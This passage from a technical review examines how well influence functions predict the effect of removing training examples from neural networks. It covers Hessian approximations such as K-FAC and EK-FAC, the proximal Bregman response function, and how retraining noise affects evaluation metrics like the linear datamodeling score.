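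Damping could explain part of weight decay's effect. Each adds a constant to every eigenvalue of the Hessian, but weight decay is part of the training loss, so it also affects retraining. Without weight decay the Hessian had no inverse, and Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to the influence calculation alone. The influence score therefore estimated the result of retraining with a penalty for moving away from the original weights, but the actual retraining had no such penalty.

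For larger image classifiers, they picked the test image with the highest loss and the 40 training images with the highest influence scores for it. They then retrained the model without each of the 40 in turn. The table gives the rank correlations for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10.

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, none | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, none |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
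| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

The small convolutional network has 2,600 weights and LeNet has 44,000. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 with about 25 million weights gave correlations below 0.15 for both test images.

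Basu and colleagues named several possible causes of this fragility. Retraining can lead to different weights with a similar loss, approximate solvers make errors, and the shape of the loss varies between architectures. They also argued that the high curvature of deep networks makes a first-order estimate inaccurate, citing their result on Iris, where the Hessian's largest eigenvalue rose with depth as the correlation fell.

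High curvature alone doesn't convincingly explain why influence estimates fail. If the loss is quadratic, its curvature is the same everywhere, and removing one example from a large dataset shifts the weights almost exactly as an influence function predicts, however large the top eigenvalue is. The estimate fails when the curvature changes over the distance the weights move, and the top eigenvalue at the starting point doesn't measure that change.

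### How strong was the evidence?

On MNIST, the results clearly separate the smallest network from the deep ones, but they are too imprecise to rank the deep ones. If the 40 images were a random sample, a correlation of 0.26 would have a 95% interval from about −0.06 to 0.53. The differences among VGG13, VGG14, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 could therefore easily be due to chance.

The CIFAR-10 results also undermine the advice to use weight decay. Without it, correlations were higher for three of the five networks and much lower only for LeNet. Basu and colleagues reasonably limit their claim about weight decay to certain architectures and datasets, but their results don't show which ones.

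The 40 images were selected for their high influence scores, so removing them should have relatively large effects, which are easier to measure. In the small convolutional network, the correlation fell considerably for images around the 30th percentile of influence scores, where the scores also vary less. But testing only the top 40 can't reveal important images that the influence function missed, so a high correlation would show only that the function ranks these 40 well.

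The correlation also depends on the test image. A test image with a high loss has a large gradient, so its loss tends to change more when a training image is removed. For the test image with median loss, LeNet's correlation on MNIST was 0.29 instead of 0.51. In the small convolutional network, the correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images, which a table with one number per network doesn't show.

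On ImageNet, the retraining was unreliable. When Basu and colleagues trained the network for two more passes through the data without removing any images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. The effect of removing one image out of 1.2 million would have to be distinguished from a change of that size. They suggested removing groups of images instead, as later studies generally do.

### The replication

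In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation. They attributed their different result to the original study's lack of repeats and statistical tests.

Fifty repeats are enough to detect an effect as large as the original one. If the correlation varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.3, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of 0.06. A fall from 0.82 to 0.56 would then be easy to detect, but a fall of 0.1 would often be missed. The result is therefore evidence against a large effect in their experiment, but it doesn't show that size has no effect.

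Epifano and colleagues also departed from the original experiment by retraining only the last layer and calculating influence scores for that layer alone. With the earlier layers fixed, training the last layer of a classifier amounts to logistic regression, whose loss is convex. This removes most of the difficulty that depth might cause. They also chose the 40 training flowers with the highest loss, not those with the highest influence. Their result shows that influence functions can work for the last layer of a larger Iris network, but it leaves open whether they work for all its weights.

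The paper also reports its statistics inconsistently. The text says that the largest Hessian eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, but a figure caption reports no significant difference. For the main result, the text gives p > 0.5 and a caption gives p > 0.05. Neither inconsistency reverses the main finding, but both make the details harder to rely on.

Epifano and colleagues reproduced the fragility on larger datasets. They trained a small fully connected network, LeNet and VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with ten repeats. Only the small network on MNIST gave a significant correlation. The original study found stronger correlations for LeNet, 0.51 on MNIST and 0.69 on CIFAR-10.

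They blamed the retraining procedure for these failures. As retraining continued from the old weights, the test loss changed smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST. They took the jump as a sign that the network had left its old minimum, which would make the comparison invalid because influence functions assume that the network stays nearby.

The optimiser, rather than the deletion, could have caused the jumps. Epifano and colleagues used Adam, which rescales its steps so that they stay large even when gradients are small. Restarting Adam at a minimum can therefore push the weights away from it, whichever example is missing. Retraining on the full dataset from the same starting point would have shown how much of the movement came from the deletion.

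They also point out that the effect of deleting one example becomes harder to measure as datasets grow. Removing one example changes the average loss by 1/150 of that example's loss on Iris, but only by 1/60,000 on MNIST. The effect shrinks about 400-fold, while the random variation between training runs may not shrink. A low correlation on a large dataset can therefore come from an inaccurate score or from an effect too small to measure.

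### Does width make influence functions worse?

Theory suggests that influence functions can work well in very wide networks. As a network becomes wider, its outputs behave more like a linear function of its weights during training, which is close to the setting the method was designed for. Zhang and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, proved that a version of the method based on this linear behaviour reaches any desired accuracy if a two-layer ReLU network is wide enough. Their proof covers squared loss with a penalty on the weights. They also found that the usual method, which multiplies by an inverse Hessian, is inaccurate when this penalty is weak.

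*A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models* (2026) tested a method related to influence functions in the limit of infinite width, where one can calculate a network's outputs without storing weights. The tests used a fully connected network on 10,000 MNIST images and a convolutional network on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, both with a penalty. The method accurately predicted how removing half of the images would change the outputs and losses on ten test images.

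These results don't directly contradict the decline that Basu and colleagues saw on Iris. Their network with 50 hidden neurons had about 400 weights for 150 flowers, so the data left many directions almost flat, but the network was far from infinitely wide. Widening a network adds flat directions and also makes its outputs more linear. The flat directions can dominate the score unless a penalty on the weights gives them some curvature.

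### The question that influence functions answer

Bae and colleagues offered a different explanation for the poor agreement with retraining. They argued that influence functions, as computed in practice, accurately approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the weights would change if one reduced the importance of an example while keeping the network's other outputs and its weights close to their current values.

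Let wₛ be the trained weights, which need not be at a minimum. To remove example z, the PBRF minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(w) − (1/n) ℓ(z, w) + ½δ‖w − wₛ‖².

The last term is the penalty that corresponds to damping. The middle term cancels the loss on z. The first term replaces the training loss with a penalty on changes in the outputs. If y is the new output on example i and yₛ is the old one, then

Dᵢ = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(yₛ) − ℓᵢ′(yₛ)(y − yₛ).

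This quantity, called a Bregman divergence, is the loss minus its tangent line at the old output, so it is smallest there.

Suppose the target is 1, the network outputs 0.8 and the loss is ½(y − 1)². Ordinary retraining would keep pushing the output towards 1. The Bregman divergence is ½(y − 0.8)², which is smallest at the current output. The trained network is therefore a minimum of the new objective even if its training was stopped early, and any change comes from removing z.

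Influence functions follow from this objective in two steps. For small changes in the weights, the outputs change approximately linearly, and the first term becomes ½(w − wₛ)ᵀG(w − wₛ), where G is the GGN. Setting the gradient of the whole objective to zero then gives

w − wₛ = (1/n)(G + δI)⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the loss on z. Multiplying by the gradient of a model output gives the damped influence score. The derivation explains why the GGN and damping belong in the formula, when they might otherwise look like compromises made for convenience.

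For each of several networks, Bae and colleagues removed 20 randomly chosen training examples, one at a time. They compared the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted with the changes obtained by retraining from the original starting weights, retraining from the trained weights, and minimising the PBRF objective. The table shows the Spearman correlations on MNIST.

| Network | From original start | From trained weights | PBRF |
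| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 deletions, a true correlation of 0.3 could easily give a measured correlation near zero. Random examples also have smaller effects than the high-influence ones in the 2020 experiments, which makes the test harder. But such noise can't explain why the same scores agree so much better with the PBRF.

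### Where the gap comes from

Bae and colleagues also measured the five parts of the gap between influence functions and retraining. They changed retraining one feature at a time until it matched the influence calculation, and measured how far the outputs on the training data moved at each step. The table shows these distances for some of their networks. The distances can be compared within a row but not between rows.

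| Network and data | Different start | Damping | Unfinished training | First-order estimate | Solver |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logistic regression, medical data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
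| Small transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

Most of the gap between influence estimates and retraining comes from different starting points, damping, and training that stopped before convergence. Bae and colleagues treat these as differences between the experiments, not as errors. In the image networks, the first-order estimate and the solver contribute almost nothing to the gap.

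The distances don't directly measure how much worse a ranking gets. Training for longer could change the outputs a lot without changing which deletion matters most, and a small change could reverse the order of two examples with similar influence. So the correlations in the previous table are more relevant for someone who wants a list of influential examples.

A further experiment supports the claim that unfinished training distorts the comparison. Bae and colleagues continued training each network twice, once with all the data and once with the example deleted, and used the difference between the results, which cancels the effect of the extra training. The rank correlation with the influence scores rose from −0.14 to 0.53 on MNIST, and from 0.24–0.57 to 0.52–0.75 on three other datasets. All the influence scores were computed with the Hessian instead of the GGN.

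Their experiments also examined the disputed effects of network size. In fully connected networks on MNIST, the error of the first-order estimate fell as width increased, and depth had no strong effect on any part of the gap. All five parts shrank with stronger weight decay, which agrees with Basu and colleagues. Of the causes originally proposed, weight decay therefore has the most support, despite the exceptions on CIFAR-10.

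Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, showed that a small difference between two training runs can grow even if training involves no randomness, so influence scores predict the effect of a deletion less and less well as training continues. Negative curvature is one possible cause of this growth. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a Hessian eigenvalue of −0.1, each step multiplies a small difference by 1.01. After 1,000 steps at constant curvature, the difference would be about 21,000 times larger.

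Scores that fail to predict retraining can still be useful. Schioppa and colleagues corrected networks' wrong predictions by briefly training the networks on the influential examples. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of the images in a subset of MNIST, then ranked every image by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of images ranked by PBRF scores included more than 80% of the mislabelled ones, and influence functions gave a similar ranking.

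Researchers now often treat the PBRF as the quantity that influence functions should estimate. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it to justify using the damped GGN, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as a remedy for the poor performance of the original formula. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) compares predictions for groups of examples with the PBRF rather than with the results of retraining.

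The PBRF starts from the same approximations as influence functions, so agreement with it shows that a calculation is accurate, not that an example caused a behaviour. The PBRF is suitable for finding mislabelled data, but determining whether a model would still reproduce a text if it had never seen it requires evidence from retraining.

### From the Hessian to K-FAC

Bae and colleagues found a small solver error, but curvature errors could still matter. Their reference calculation already used the GGN, so the solver error doesn't include the error from replacing the Hessian with the GGN. They also ran LiSSA for 5,000 or 10,000 steps and averaged five runs, which takes too much compute for most large models. Their results show that a long enough calculation can invert the damped GGN of a small network accurately, but not how well K-FAC inverts it.

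K-FAC reaches its approximation of the Hessian in stages, and each stage discards something different:

1. The GGN drops the leftover term, which shrinks as the network fits its training data.
2. The block-diagonal GGN sets all curvature between layers to zero. One can then invert each layer's block separately.
3. EK-FAC restricts the eigenvectors of each block to Kronecker products of two smaller sets of eigenvectors. It then measures the average squared gradient along each one and uses this as the eigenvalue.
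4. K-FAC keeps the same eigenvectors but calculates each eigenvalue as a product of two averages.

Dropping the leftover term matters less in a ReLU network, because the output is linear in the weights of any one layer except at the points where a neuron switches on or off. The leftover term therefore affects only the curvature between layers, which the block-diagonal step discards anyway.

A layer with a single weight shows how the last two stages differ. On each example, the gradient is ab, where a is the layer's input and b is the gradient with respect to its output. Suppose both are 2 on one example and 0 on another. The correct curvature is the average of a²b², which is (16 + 0)/2 = 8. K-FAC multiplies the average of a² by the average of b², which gives 2 × 2 = 4. It halves the curvature because it does not account for large inputs and large gradients occurring together. EK-FAC averages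 the squared gradient directly and gets 8.

When a network has many weights, EK-FAC can still use the wrong eigenvectors. Its eigenvectors for each layer's block are Kronecker products, so if the true ones aren't, neither correcting the eigenvalues nor using more examples will make them match.

### How much each step costs

Hong and colleagues measured these losses on Digits, a dataset of 1,797 handwritten digits stored as 8 × 8-pixel images. The networks were small enough to compute every matrix exactly, and they used smooth tanh functions instead of ReLU so that the leftover term of the Hessian affected the curvature within layers too.

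They judged the scores by their LDS, using 100 random halves of the training data as the subsets. For each setting, they trained 50 networks on each half, about 5,000 in total, and averaged the outputs of each group of 50 to remove much of the randomness from training.

More accurate matrices generally gave better scores. The Hessian and GGN did best, followed by the block-diagonal GGN, EK-FAC and K-FAC. For a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the table breaks down the total matrix error and the total fall in LDS between the Hessian and K-FAC. Each cell gives the share of the error, then the share of the fall in LDS. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

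| Step | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hessian to GGN | 4% / 72% | 3% / 19% | 0% / 5% |
| GGN to block-diagonal | 7% / 13% | 13% / 26% | 8% / 47% |
| Block-diagonal to EK-FAC | 30% / −2% | 27% / 30% | 51% / 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% / 18% | 58% / 24% | 41% / 39% |

The step that adds the most matrix error often isn't the one that lowers LDS most. After 10 epochs, replacing the Hessian with the GGN accounted for 4% of the error but 72% of the fall in LDS. After 1,000 epochs, the network fitted its data better and this step hardly mattered, as expected from the formula for the term the GGN omits. Ignoring curvature between layers then lowered LDS most.

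Hong and colleagues' error measure helps explain the mismatch. They multiply a training gradient by the approximate inverse and then by the true Hessian, and measure how far the result is from the original gradient. If the approximation has the right eigenvector but estimates its eigenvalue ν as ν̂, the squared relative error in that direction is (ν/ν̂ − 1)². This error is 81 when the estimate is ten times too small, but 0.81 when it is ten times too large. A few badly underestimated eigenvalues can therefore dominate the total even if they have little effect on a ranking.

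Hong and colleagues' results only partly support the conclusion in their abstract that K-FAC's eigenvalue errors account for most of both the matrix error and the loss of influence quality. These errors caused the largest share of the matrix error in most settings, though not after 1,000 epochs. Their largest share of the fall in LDS was 46%, in a network with one hidden layer.

These LDS figures are shares of a total, so we can't tell from the 72% after 10 epochs and the 5% after 1,000 which fall was larger in absolute terms. Hong and colleagues describe the first as a drop of about 72 percentage points, but the four figures in each setting add up to 100%, as shares of a total would.

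The signs also change between their tables. The LDS changes add up to −100 when they vary the training time or depth, but to +100 when they vary the width. The positive signs would mean that every simplification improved the scores in those networks, which contradicts their own account that the methods rank in the same order at every width. They most likely divided by a negative total in one case and by its absolute value in the other. If the width results are read as shares of a loss, K-FAC's eigenvalues cause 31% to 35% of the fall in LDS, and the block-diagonal step causes 25% to 47%.

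Hong and colleagues used no damping in these comparisons. They inverted only eigenvalues whose absolute value exceeded 10⁻⁴ and set the inverse to zero for the rest. This cut-off removed the flattest directions, where errors in an inverse can be largest, but it also created a sharp jump. An eigenvalue of 0.00011 has an inverse of about 9,100, but if an approximation lowers it to 0.00009, its contribution disappears. They didn't test other cut-offs, so some of the differences between methods could depend on this choice.

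It is also unclear how far the results apply to other networks. Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC's eigenvalue correction didn't clearly improve attribution in language models, so they used K-FAC. They worked with compressed gradients, which may change how much the correction matters.

Sampling noise in the curvature matrix can be much smaller than these approximation errors. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026), which traces the outputs of vision-language models to training examples, estimated the curvature from separate sets of examples, and the resulting influence rankings had a rank correlation of 0.993. But the matrix's largest eigenvalue was only 2.55 times its smallest, so inverting it hardly changed the relative weight of different directions. Such close agreement is less likely when the inverse greatly magnifies flat directions. When the study used the raw Hessian, the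 solver repeatedly encountered negative curvature and stopped early, and the scores depended strongly on how many steps it was allowed.

### What a better inverse gains

Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, tested directly whether a more accurate inverse improves influence scores. Their method, ASTRA, combines EK-FAC with the step-by-step corrections of LiSSA:

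uₜ = uₜ₋₁ − η(K + δI)⁻¹[(Gₜ + δI)uₜ₋₁ − g′],

where K is the EK-FAC matrix, Gₜ is the GGN of a fresh random batch and g′ is the gradient of the query. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, the first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it towards the answer for the full GGN, including curvature between layers.

The inverse of K makes steps longer in flat directions and shorter in steep ones. In the earlier example with eigenvalues of 100 and 0.01, plain LiSSA was still missing 90% of the solution's flat part after 1,000 steps. Suppose EK-FAC estimates the eigenvalues as 50 and 0.02, so each is wrong by a factor of two. With a step size of 0.5 and no damping or batch noise, ASTRA solves the steep direction in one step and is missing only 0.3% of the flat part after 20 steps. A rough approximation is therefore good enough to scale the solver's steps, even if its inverse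 would be inaccurate.

Wang and colleagues tested ASTRA on fully connected networks, the convolutional network ResNet-9 and the language model GPT-2. They retrained on 100 random halves of the data and calculated the LDS for 100 queries. With the same damping, ASTRA did better than EK-FAC in almost all settings, and it usually converged within 200 steps. Its LDS was around 0.5 in many settings, and often reached 0.6 when they averaged the scores of several networks trained with different random seeds.

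The largest gain was on ResNet-9, where the LDS rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC to 0.6 with ASTRA. EK-FAC makes extra assumptions for convolutional layers, such as that gradients at different positions in an image are uncorrelated, so there was more error for ASTRA to correct. The 0.6 also reflects averaging over several networks, so the better inverse may not account for the whole gain.

These results are the strongest evidence that curvature error matters in practice, because the damping and the retrained networks stayed the same while the approximate inverse became more accurate. They also qualify the original finding of fragility. An LDS of 0.5 is far from perfect, but it shows that influence functions can predict the effect of removing large groups of training examples, even when the network's loss isn't convex. This score isn't directly comparable with the correlations for single deletions,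 because removing half the data has a much larger effect and the measured outputs are averages over several training runs.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether flat directions matter. On two image datasets, with damping of 10⁻⁴, they kept only the parts of the solution along eigenvectors with eigenvalues above a threshold, which they varied from 10⁻¹ to 10⁻⁵. Discarding the flatter directions clearly lowered the LDS. With plain LiSSA, the LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, as the flat ones slowly converged.

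They ran this test on a single query per dataset and used EK-FAC's approximate eigenvectors, so it doesn't establish where useful directions end and noise begins. But it gives more reason to suspect that the cut-off on Digits affected the comparison. Eigenvalues have different scales in different networks, so a cut-off of 10⁻⁴ may have removed little there. Or it may have removed directions that help to predict retraining, and the comparison could then have missed some of the benefit of a more accurate matrix.

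## How much of the retraining result used as ground truth is noise?

Even a perfect influence score can't fully match a retraining result that is partly random. As datasets grow, the effect of deleting one example shrinks, but the variation between random seeds may not. These seeds set the initial weights and batch order.

Suppose the loss on a test example varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and deleting a training example changes that loss by 0.01 on average. The difference between the average losses of R runs with the training example and R runs without it has a standard error of 0.1√(2/R). The effect is twice this standard error when there are 800 runs of each kind.

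### Can the effect of one example be told from noise?

Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, tested how often the effect of deleting a single image can be distinguished from this noise. They used two datasets small enough that they could delete each training image in turn: 150 images of three kinds of handwritten digit, and 500 CIFAR-10 images. For each deletion, they used a t-test to compare the losses of 50 networks trained with the image and 50 trained without it on each test image. Each group of 50 came from ten training runs of a small convolutional network, with the last five checkpoints kept from each run. A high p-value means noise alone could easily explain the difference in loss. The table shows the average p-values.

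| What varied between runs | Digits | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial weights | 0.331 | 0.692 |
| Batch order | 0.025 | 0.487 or 0.623 |

The last cell has two values because two tables in the paper give different values for the same experiment. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that initialisation adds more noise than batch order. The results on digits support this clearly, but those on CIFAR-10 do so much less if 0.623 is the correct value. All the batch-order runs started from the same initial weights. An image could consistently lower the loss from those weights but raise it from others, so a low p-value in these runs is little evidence about other initialisations.

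The p-values are more useful for comparing settings than as probabilities. If no deletion had any effect, a valid test would give p-values that average 0.5, yet several of the reported averages are higher. One possible reason is that the networks with and without an image shared their initial weights, which the test doesn't account for. The printed formula also has an error that makes the p-values too low. It treats all 2,500 differences between the two groups of 50 networks as independent, so the standard error is too small.

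Nguyen and colleagues also reported that larger models are noisier, but part of that comparison is unfair. Their main table lists averages on the digits of 0.025 for a network with two convolutional layers and 0.370 for one with three. The 0.025 comes from varying the batch order, whereas the 0.370 comes from varying the initial weights, according to their appendix. When the initial weights varied for both networks, the averages were 0.331 and 0.370 on the digits, and 0.692 and 0.687 on CIFAR-10. Better evidence comes from a fine-tuned vision transformer, which averaged 0.786 on the digits when only the batch order varied.

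They advise trusting attribution only for pairs of training and test images whose effect is consistent across runs. Such pairs were rare. Every experiment with a convolutional network had some, but the vision transformers had practically none. A valid test with a threshold of 0.05 would select about 6,750 of the 135,000 digit pairs even if no deletion had any effect, so a pair should pass the test again on fresh runs.

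For none of the attribution methods tested, including influence functions, did the average scores correlate with the average effect of retraining. With only ten seeds, those averages could still be mostly noise, so the lack of correlation doesn't prove that the scores are wrong. The scores did correlate with the effect of one additional training step on an example, which is a much smaller change than retraining.

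### The linear datamodeling score

Removing many examples at once produces a larger effect, which is why most recent studies use the LDS. They compute it as follows:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, usually halves.
2. Train R networks on each subset with different seeds, and average their outputs on a test example, or query.
3. Predict the output for each subset by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in it.
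4. Calculate Spearman's rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs across subsets.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for other queries, reusing the same networks, and average the correlations.

Suppose each of n examples moves the output by about d, some up and some down, and the effects add up. The outputs of models trained on random halves of the data then have a standard deviation of about d√n/2. With 50,000 examples this is 112d, so the signal from comparing halves is about a hundred times larger than the effect of deleting one example.

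The LDS measures how well a method ranks subsets of the training data. A method can score well by getting thousands of small effects roughly right and still be wrong about which ten examples matter most.

### How retraining noise lowers the score

Averaging over R seeds reduces the noise in the outputs but doesn't remove it. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) calculates how much the remaining noise lowers the LDS. The derivation uses the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. Let F be a subset's output averaged over infinitely many seeds, and G the output that the attribution method predicts.

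1. The average output of R networks is F plus noise. If the noise in one network has variance v, the noise in the average has variance v/R.
2. The noise has mean zero for every subset and is independent of G, so it doesn't change the covariance between the predicted and measured outputs.
3. The noise does raise the variance of the measured outputs, from Var(F) to Var(F) + v/R. With r = v/Var(F), this is Var(F)(1 + r/R).
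4. A correlation is the covariance divided by both standard deviations, so the measured correlation is

ρ / √(1 + r/R),

where ρ is the correlation without retraining noise.

Vary and colleagues estimated r from networks retrained on 300 halves of CIFAR-10, with 40 seeds per half, and on 400 halves each of QNLI and WikiText-2, with 20 seeds per half. The QNLI task is to judge whether a sentence answers a question, and WikiText-2 is a collection of Wikipedia text. The table gives the median r over queries and the correlation one would measure if the true correlation were 0.6.

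| Data and model | Median r | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-9 | 3.43 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| QNLI, BERT | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| WikiText-2, GPT-2 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.59 |

On CIFAR-10, a perfect attribution method would reach a measured correlation of only 0.48 with one seed per subset and 0.77 with five. Adding more subsets would make the measured correlation more precise but wouldn't move it closer to the true one.

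The CIFAR-10 networks started from random weights, whereas BERT and GPT-2 started from fixed pretrained weights. This probably explains much of the difference in r, consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion about initialisation. But the tasks and architectures also differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

The CIFAR-10 ratio also shows roughly how impractical it is to measure the effect of deleting a single image. If the effects of examples add up as assumed above, the standard deviation between seeds is √3.43 × 112d, or about 207 times the effect of a typical image. Estimating that effect with a standard error half its size would take about 340,000 training runs with the image and as many without it.

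LDS values from different datasets, or from studies that average different numbers of seeds, therefore aren't directly comparable. A score of 0.29 on CIFAR-10 and one of 0.55 on QNLI, each with one seed, could come from equally accurate methods. Comparing methods on the same retrained networks is much safer, because for any one query the noise shrinks every method's expected correlation by the same factor. The noise is thus unlikely to explain ASTRA's advantage over EK-FAC.

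### Correcting for the noise

Two seeds per subset are enough to estimate the noise and subtract it. The variance between the outputs of networks trained on the same subset estimates v, the noise variance of a single network. Averaging over R seeds reduces the noise variance to v/R, so subtracting v/R from the variance of the averaged outputs gives an estimate of Var(F), the variance due to the choice of subset. This estimate replaces the inflated variance in the correlation.

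For example, let Var(F) be 1 and v be 3.43. With two seeds, the averaged outputs have a variance of 1 + 3.43/2 = 2.715, and a true correlation of 0.6 appears as 0.36. Subtracting 1.715 from the variance restores the correlation to 0.6. This correction multiplies the correlation by 1.65 and random error by about the same factor, so it still needs a reasonable number of subsets.

Without the correction, a researcher with a fixed budget must trade more seeds, which reduce the bias, against more subsets, which reduce the random error. Vary and colleagues proved that the error bound for the best compromise falls as N^(−1/3), where N is the total number of retrainings. With the correction, it falls as N^(−1/2). By these rates, halving the error takes eight times as many retrainings without the correction and four times as many with it. On CIFAR-10, corrected estimates from two seeds had much less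 bias than uncorrected estimates from 20.

Their software keeps the corrected variance at or above a quarter of the measured variance, which prevents extreme corrections. With two seeds, the correction therefore removes only part of the attenuation for queries whose r exceeds 6.

The same estimate of r can also be used to reproduce the conventional five-seed LDS from two seeds per subset, including its attenuation. This took between a fifth and half as many retrainings as training five networks per subset.

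The proofs cover Pearson correlations. Converting the results to Spearman's rank correlation requires the assumption that the predicted and actual outputs are jointly Gaussian. Under that assumption, a Pearson correlation of 0.6 corresponds to a rank correlation of 0.58. Across 220 combinations of dataset, method and number of seeds, the measured rank correlations differed from the Gaussian prediction by less than 0.006 on average over queries.

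Spearman's correlation has a separate bias when there are few subsets. With M subsets, its average error is 3(τ − ρₛ)/(M + 1), where ρₛ is the true rank correlation and τ is the true Kendall correlation, which is usually smaller. For Gaussian data with ρₛ = 0.58, τ is 0.41, so the measured value averages 0.48 with four subsets and 0.577 with a hundred.

On CIFAR-10, removing this bias made estimates from 32 subsets as accurate as uncorrected estimates from 96. With four subsets, the error was 3.2% of the score, but that result used 160 networks, 40 per subset, and averaged over 2,000 queries. Random error would be much larger for a single query.

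### Noise in the attribution scores

Attribution scores are noisy too. They depend on the seed of the network used to compute them, and some methods add more randomness, such as TRAK's random projections or the sampled outputs EK-FAC uses to estimate curvature. Averaging scores from E networks reduces this noise. If the noise in one network's scores has c times the variance of the signal, the noise left after averaging multiplies the scores' correlation with the retraining results by about 1/√(1 + c/E).

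Vary and colleagues used this formula to predict how much a larger ensemble would help. With c = 2, going from two networks to ten should multiply the LDS by √(2/1.2) = 1.29, so a score of 0.40 would become 0.52. Their forecasts from two networks were within 0.008 of the measured values on all three datasets, except for the noisiest version of TRAK on CIFAR-10, which needed five networks to reach that accuracy.

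It is fair to correct the LDS for retraining noise, because that noise is a defect of the test. But when attribution scores are computed from a single network, the reported LDS should include the noise in those scores, because anyone who uses the method has to use the scores with that noise.

### Predicting the distribution over training runs

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the randomness of training as part of what attribution should predict. Training on a dataset produces a distribution of possible models, and deleting an example changes that distribution. The example's influence can be defined as the change in the average output, the change in the variance, or the distance between the distributions with and without the example.

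Deleting an example can change how much a model's output varies between training runs without changing the average output. Suppose a model outputs 0.5 after every run on the full data, but 0 or 1 with equal chance after one example is deleted. The average is still 0.5, so a measure based on the average would show no influence, although the deletion makes the model unpredictable. Mlodozeniec and colleagues found a less extreme case in a small regression task, where removing one data point changed the average output only modestly but made the output much more uncertain. On MNIST, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would reduce the variance between runs, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

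The standard LDS tests only whether a method predicts the average. Mlodozeniec and colleagues propose versions that test other properties of the distribution. They also argue that influence functions agree poorly with single deletions because the signal-to-noise ratio is low, not because the method has a basic flaw. The CIFAR-10 calculation above supports the noise explanation, but a noisy test can't show that the scores are right either. Averaging over seeds, however many, also wouldn't remove the gaps that Bae and colleagues measured, such as the one from unfinished training.

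Their main theoretical result derives influence functions without assuming a convex loss or a unique minimum. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of an example through every training step. Let xₜ be the rate at which the weights at step t change as one lowers the importance of example z. Differentiating a step of full-batch gradient descent with learning rate η gives

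xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − η(Hₜxₜ − gₜ),

where Hₜ is the Hessian at step t and gₜ is the gradient of the loss on z. If the weights settle at a minimum, Hₜ and gₜ stop changing, and xₜ settles where Hx = g. The solution is H⁻¹g, the usual influence function.

The update for xₜ is LiSSA's update without damping, except that the Hessian and the gradient change as the network trains. Training for T steps at constant curvature therefore acts like damping of about 1/(ηT). With η = 0.1 and an eigenvalue of 0.001, xₜ covers only 63% of the distance to its limit in 10,000 steps. If a network has many small eigenvalues, the influence function can be far from the effect of the actual training.

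The theorem covers training with random batches, provided the learning rate decays suitably and the weights converge to a local minimum fast enough. The Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues must also stay above a positive bound. In directions with no curvature, xₜ grows by ηg at every step, so the gradient of z must have no component in those directions at the minimum. These conditions are weaker than convexity but still hard to meet, because real training stops early and the bulk of the spectrum extends close to zero.

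Mlodozeniec and colleagues checked the result on a small network that predicts concrete strength. The correlation between the predictions of unrolled differentiation and influence functions rose to about 0.9 late in training. The flat directions, which influence functions ignore, contributed very little to the predicted changes.

One can train several networks and add H⁻¹g/n to the weights of each. The shifted networks approximate a sample of networks trained without the example. This takes much less compute than retraining for every deletion, but the evidence that it predicts more than the average retraining result comes from small tasks.

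### Fixing the seed

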